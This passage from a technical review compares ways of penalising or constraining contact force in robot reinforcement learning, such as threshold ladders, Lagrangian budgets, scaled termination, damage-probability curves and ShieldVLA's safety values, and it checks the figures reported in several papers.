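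Including the force limit as an input mattered more when the limit was tight. At 6.5 N, the full method succeeded within the limit in 36.9% of attempts, against 3.1% for the version without this input. The full method also moved faster as the limit rose, while the other version's speed barely changed. The full method sped up partly because the reward includes a target speed that increases with the limit. At 5.5 N, below the training range, it never stayed within the limit, although it usually inserted the peg.

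In another ablation, He and Deng fixed the trained policies' gain at the middle of its permitted range, and success in the hard cases fell by 14.3 percentage points. Requesting one constant gain and letting the controller move it into the permitted range made no significant difference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a suitable gain rather than adjusting it continuously.

None of the versions used a binary penalty or a hinge starting exactly at the limit, so the gap between 85.8% and 50.1% shows the benefit of a learned controller over a fixed one, but not the benefit of starting the hinge early.

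### A ladder of thresholds

A ladder is the sum of several binary costs, each with its own force threshold. Suppose exceeding 10 N adds 1 to the cost, exceeding 20 N adds another 4 and exceeding 40 N adds another 20. The three steps of the strike on the cup then have costs of 1, 5 and 1. The cost cannot exceed 25, so a 60 N impact and a simulator error of a million newtons both receive that cost.

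Adding thresholds also helps when forces are so far above a single threshold that the gradient of the binary cost vanishes. In the earlier example of normally distributed forces with a mean of 40 N, one threshold at 20 N gives a slope of 0.00003. Adding thresholds at 30 N and 40 N, each with a weight of 1, raises the slope to about 0.09. The gradient still vanishes when forces are well above the highest threshold.

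Between thresholds, using less force does not lower the cost. In the first ladder, 21 N and 39 N have the same cost, so a robot that works faster with more force may learn to apply just under 40 N. Closer thresholds reduce this effect, and with many small steps the ladder approaches a graded cost.

The designer can avoid choosing weights by giving each threshold its own budget. For example, the force could be allowed to exceed 10 N in at most 5% of episodes, 20 N in 0.5% and 40 N in 0.05%. These budgets are easy to interpret, but the last is hard to check, because estimating a rate of 0.05% with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 200,000 episodes.

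### Separate budgets for rate and excess

A designer can keep the binary and hinge costs separate and give each its own budget and multiplier. Training then uses:

r − λ₁[F > f] − λ₂·max(0, F − f)

This has the same form as a fixed charge plus an excess, but the weights adjust during training. With λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 0.2, an excess of 5 N has a cost of 5 and an excess of 50 N has a cost of 14. If the violation rate falls below its budget and λ₁ drops to zero, these costs become 1 and 10, so the cost of the larger excess is ten times that of the smaller one instead of about three times.

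*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) provides both types of limit, one on the probability of an event and one on the expected value of a quantity. Kim and colleagues also used both types for walking robots, but applied them to different quantities. Applying both to the same force limits how often violations occur as well as their average severity, which neither limit does alone.

Both budgets still limit averages. Limits of 5% on the violation rate and 0.5 N on the expected peak excess, for example, accept a robot that exceeds the threshold by 50 N in 1% of episodes. It may seem natural to limit the average excess per violation instead, for example to 10 N:

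E[excess] − 10·P(violation) ≤ 0

For this robot the left side is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it breaks the limit. But it could comply by exceeding the threshold very slightly in another 4% of episodes, which would make the left side 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The rule therefore gives the robot a reason to commit extra mild violations unless there is a tight budget on the violation rate.

### Ending the reward after a violation

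Some tasks end as soon as the force is too high. In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, a fragile peg breaks above a threshold and the robot fails. *CaT* (2024), short for Constraints as Terminations, warns that ending an episode after any violation can make a robot too cautious and impair learning. The method instead ends future reward with a probability that grows with the violation:

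δ = p·min(1, excess/x)

Here p is the highest permitted probability and x is a running average of the largest violation in each training batch. The robot keeps moving after such a termination and loses only future reward, which training represents by multiplying later rewards by 1 − δ.

With p = 0.25 and x = 20 N, the strike's excesses of 2, 20 and 5 N give probabilities of 0.025, 0.25 and 0.0625. The robot keeps 0.975 × 0.75 × 0.9375 = 69% of the reward still to come, whereas it would keep none if the episode ended at the first violation.

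The method needs no cost critic and little new code. If the robot has several constraints, δ is the highest of their probabilities. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) notes that simultaneous violations therefore do not add up to an overwhelming penalty, and that a designer can add constraints without retuning the others. The drawback is that a second, smaller violation in the same step adds no penalty.

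The running scale x makes constraints in different units comparable and keeps the signal strong as violations shrink. However, the same force can have a different penalty later in training. A 5 N excess has a termination probability of 0.0625 when x is 20 N but 0.25 when x is 5 N. A simulator error can also raise x. If x rose to 1,000 N, the probability for a 5 N excess would fall to 0.00125.

*SoloParkour* (2024), which trained legged robots to cross obstacles, takes the square root of each violation to reduce this sensitivity. In the example, the probability for 5 N would fall by a factor of 7 instead of 50. But a 20 N excess would count only twice as much as a 5 N excess, instead of four times. *SoloParkour* sets p to 1 for hard constraints and raises it gradually for soft ones, so the robot can explore agile movements first.

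Scaled termination does not let the designer enforce a budget. As *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains, the best policy will generally accept some violations if they earn more reward than it loses through the risk of termination. With x = 20 N, p = 0.25 and 100 units of reward still to come, a 1 N excess reduces expected reward by 1.25 units. If pushing that much harder gains the robot 2 units, it will do so. p therefore acts like a penalty weight.

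The penalty also depends on when the contact happens. The same strike reduces future reward by 31 units if 100 remain, but by only 1.6 if 5 remain. This works poorly for tasks such as insertion or handover, where the hardest contact may come just before the end. Future rewards must also be positive, because if they are negative, the robot benefits from ending them.

### A curve for the probability of damage

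If a designer knows how likely each force is to cause damage, that probability can be the cost. If a cup has a 1% chance of breaking at 10 N and a 90% chance at 30 N, those forces have costs of 0.01 and 0.9. When each impact hits a new cup, the total cost is the expected number of broken cups, and the budget limits that number. For repeated contact with one cup, it is usually better to count only the probability at the peak force. Adding 0.01 for each of 50 steps at 10 N would give 0.5, even though a cup that survived the first step would probably survive the rest.

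In 2019, Huang and colleagues used a similar idea to train a robot hand to be gentle. Their acceptability function falls from 1 to 0 as the impact m, the increase in force from one step to the next, grows:

a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ₁(m − λ₂)))

λ₂ is the impact at which acceptability is one half, and λ₁ sets how sharply acceptability falls. Ideally, the curve would come from data on real damage, but Huang and colleagues did not have enough, so they set both parameters to 2. The penalty at each sensor is the impact m multiplied by one minus its acceptability, (1 − a(m))·m.

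| Impact m | 1 − a(m) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 N | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 N | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 N | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 N | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| 5 N | 0.998 | 4.99 |

A plain damage probability flattens near 1, but multiplying it by m keeps the penalty growing with severity. The curve also penalizes a gradual push less than a sudden one. Reaching 5 N in one step gives a total penalty of 4.99, compared with 0.60 in five equal steps and 0.24 in ten. A linear penalty on impact would be 5 in all three cases. At the hand's control rate of 20 steps per second, ten steps take half a second.

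*Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a related penalty to stress inside a simulated object. The penalty becomes sharper near a chosen stress threshold. It is based on the maximum stress rather than the average because a firm grasp and a pinch at one corner can produce nearly the same average, though the pinch is much more likely to cause damage.

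### Why the robot hand avoided all contact

Huang and colleagues tested their penalty on a five-fingered hand that had to press a block with more than 5 N. A successful press earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Without the penalty, the simulated hand learned the task quickly but pressed abruptly. With the penalty, it reliably learned not to touch anything, because it encountered the penalty for contact before it discovered the reward.

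They tried to counter this with a second reward, for curiosity. One version rewarded the hand when its next state was hard to predict. The hand then explored unusual finger positions with little contact, and it still did not learn to press the block.

The more successful version rewarded the hand when the *impact penalty* was hard to predict. Five neural networks learned to predict the penalty, and the hand earned more when the actual penalty was unlikely under their predictions. The reward applied only during contact that caused an impact. A second acceptability curve, b, combined it with the penalty:

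b × surprise + (1 − b) × penalty

The value of b falls from close to 1 for small impacts, where curiosity mostly replaces the penalty, to close to 0 for large impacts, where the full penalty remains. A more permissive curve makes the task easier to learn but allows harder impacts on average.

When the simulated hand explored without a task, with curiosity about its next state and no impact penalty, the largest impact in each episode was usually between 5 and 15 N. Adding the penalty lowered this to between 0 and 5 N, whether the curiosity was about the next state or the penalty, but curiosity about the penalty led to more gentle touching. On the pressing task, the hand with curiosity about the penalty learned as quickly as the hand with no impact penalty, and its successful presses had lower impacts.

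A harder version used a fragile block that broke if any impact exceeded 3 N. Breaking it ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, while success earned 5. A hand trained with only these rewards broke the block a few times and then avoided it. Adding the graded penalty helped, and curiosity about the penalty led to the fastest learning. A binary penalty for breakage can therefore cause contact avoidance, just as a graded penalty can.

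The ranking was the same on a physical hand after 25,000 training steps. Only the hand trained with curiosity about the penalty learned both tasks effectively. The physical tests used three training runs and the simulated tests used five. The results appear as learning curves and histograms rather than success rates.

Huang and colleagues considered a constraint on total force or impact but objected that the designer would have to know the minimum the task requires. A Lagrangian method could still help, because a low initial multiplier would let the hand discover the task before the penalty grew. They did not test this. The stress-guided method similarly teaches the task in a rigid simulation before introducing soft objects and the stress penalty.

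In ContactRL, Mulkana and colleagues avoid the problem by making the force reward positive for contact below 50 N. The arm also earns a bonus of 500 for reaching the object in a person's hand. Doubling only the weight of the force term still made the arm too cautious. A reward of this form also should not be used unchanged as a constrained cost, because a 10 N touch would have a cost of −40 and would cancel a 90 N impact with a cost of 40.

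### Training on force and judging by violations

ContactRL, like Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning, trains on a graded signal and reports how often the force exceeds a limit. This is reasonable if the graded signal is easier to learn from and the limit is what matters in use. But the graded signal and the rate of violations can rank behaviours differently.

A lower force penalty during training does not guarantee a lower violation rate, so the designer should measure both. Under He and Deng's penalty, ten steps at 95% of the force limit receive a total penalty of 8.1, while one step at 105% receives 3.8. If a robot can replace the first contact with the second, doing so lowers the penalty but changes the binary test's result from success to failure.

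One way to connect them is to use the graded cost in the policy update and the violation rate in the multiplier update:

- Policy: maximise r − λ·max(0, F − f).
- Multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(violation rate − d)).

The force penalty then becomes stronger until the violation rate reaches its budget d. The two updates no longer come from the same Lagrangian, so the usual theory does not guarantee that the rate will reach d. Suppose a robot goes from exceeding the force limit by 50 N in 1% of episodes to exceeding it by 5 N in 4%. Its average excess falls from 0.5 N to 0.2 N, but its violation rate quadruples, so a stronger force penalty could increase the violation rate.

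Mulkana and colleagues compare ContactRL with two constrained algorithms, CPO and SAC-Lagrangian. All three had to take an object from a simulated hand without exceeding 50 N.

| Method | Success | Violations | Violation rate | Mean force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 1 | 0.20% | 9.9 N |
| CPO | 33.33% | 7 | 2.41% | 6.1 N |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 1 | 0.20% | 14.8 N |

ContactRL completed many more handovers than SAC-Lagrangian (the abstract gives ContactRL's success rate as 87.7%), but the two had the same violation rate. CPO had the lowest mean force but the most violations.

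The paper does not state which cost or budget the constrained algorithms used, so readers cannot judge whether the comparison was fair. A binary cost with a budget of zero could have discouraged SAC-Lagrangian from approaching the hand at all, while a graded cost with a loose budget might have produced more successes. Mulkana and colleagues tested five sets of reward weights for ContactRL but do not describe any tuning of the other two methods. They say every method had the same observations, including force feedback, but the observations listed for ContactRL are only positions and velocity.

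The published violation rates also do not match the evaluation's 1,000 episodes. One violation would be 0.1% and seven would be 0.7%, but the published rates imply about 500 and 290 episodes. The difference between one and seven violations could be due to chance, since two equally safe methods with the same number of episodes would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The comparison is reasonable evidence that ContactRL suits this task, but it does not show that a force reward is better than a constraint.

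### ShieldVLA

*ShieldVLA* replaces the summed cost with the worst point of a future path. Each state has a safety margin ℓ, which is positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The safety value is:

V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over t of γᵗℓ(s_t)

One approach comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that identifies states from which a system can stay safe. Without discounting, a path's value is its lowest margin, so a path with margins of 2, 1, −3 and 2 has a value of −3, and ten steps at −3 have the same value as one. A negative value means that even the safest policy cannot avoid a violation.

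A learned critic estimates this safety value for each action, and the estimate determines what the policy trains for. The policy trains only for the task if the estimate is above a small threshold, and only to raise the safety value if it is below. This avoids penalising the robot in states that the critic estimates to be safe.

The margins come from a vision-language model that scores each camera image. For navigation, it rates the distance to the nearest obstacle, the robot's heading, contact, hidden obstacles and room to manoeuvre. A logistic regression, fitted to one safe-or-unsafe label per episode, converts the weighted score into an estimated probability of a violation. The margin is the negative log-odds of that probability, so 10% gives a margin of 2.2 and 90% gives −2.2. The margin therefore measures the visible risk of a violation and does not measure the force of contact.

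The ablation replaced these scores with a binary margin of 1 for safe states and −5 for collisions. Each table cell gives the success rate and the mean cost per episode. Success requires reaching the goal without any violation.

| Task | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA, binary margin | ShieldVLA, graded margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 22%, 2.7 | Not tested | 32%, 1.3 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 34%, 14.6 | 31%, 2.8 | 54%, 6.9 |
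| Household navigation | 59%, 1.8 | 65%, 1.6 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Household fetching | 34%, 9.0 | 60%, 7.1 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Robot arm reaching | 34%, 13.4 | 25%, 1.2 | 45%, 3.5 |

With graded margins, ShieldVLA succeeded more often and had a lower cost than SafeVLA on all five tasks. The five cost reductions average about 47%, not the 57% the paper reports. The reported gain of 13 percentage points in success matches the results.

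The effect of grading is less consistent. Graded margins led to many more successes in TurtleBot navigation and arm reaching, but also raised the cost two- to threefold. In fetching, they reduced both cost and success. They improved both measures only in household navigation, where the success rates differed by three points, no more than the usual variation between training runs. The binary version already had a lower cost than SafeVLA on all four tasks, so most of the cost reduction does not depend on grading.

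According to the paper, a binary margin gives no warning before a collision, so the critic blocks too many safe actions. This explanation fits the two tasks where the binary version had low costs and few successes, but it doesn't fit fetching. The graded scores also include information that the collision signal lacks, such as the robot's heading, so the ablation varies how much information the supervision contains as well as whether the costs are graded or binary.

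On TurtleBot images from shortly before contact, a smaller scoring model was almost no better than chance at distinguishing safe from unsafe cases. Yet the policy trained with its scores succeeded in 56% of episodes at a cost of 7.6, compared with 54% and 6.9 for the policy trained with the larger model's scores. The scores may be more informative at other points in an episode, but accurate grading just before contact does not seem to explain ShieldVLA's success on this task.
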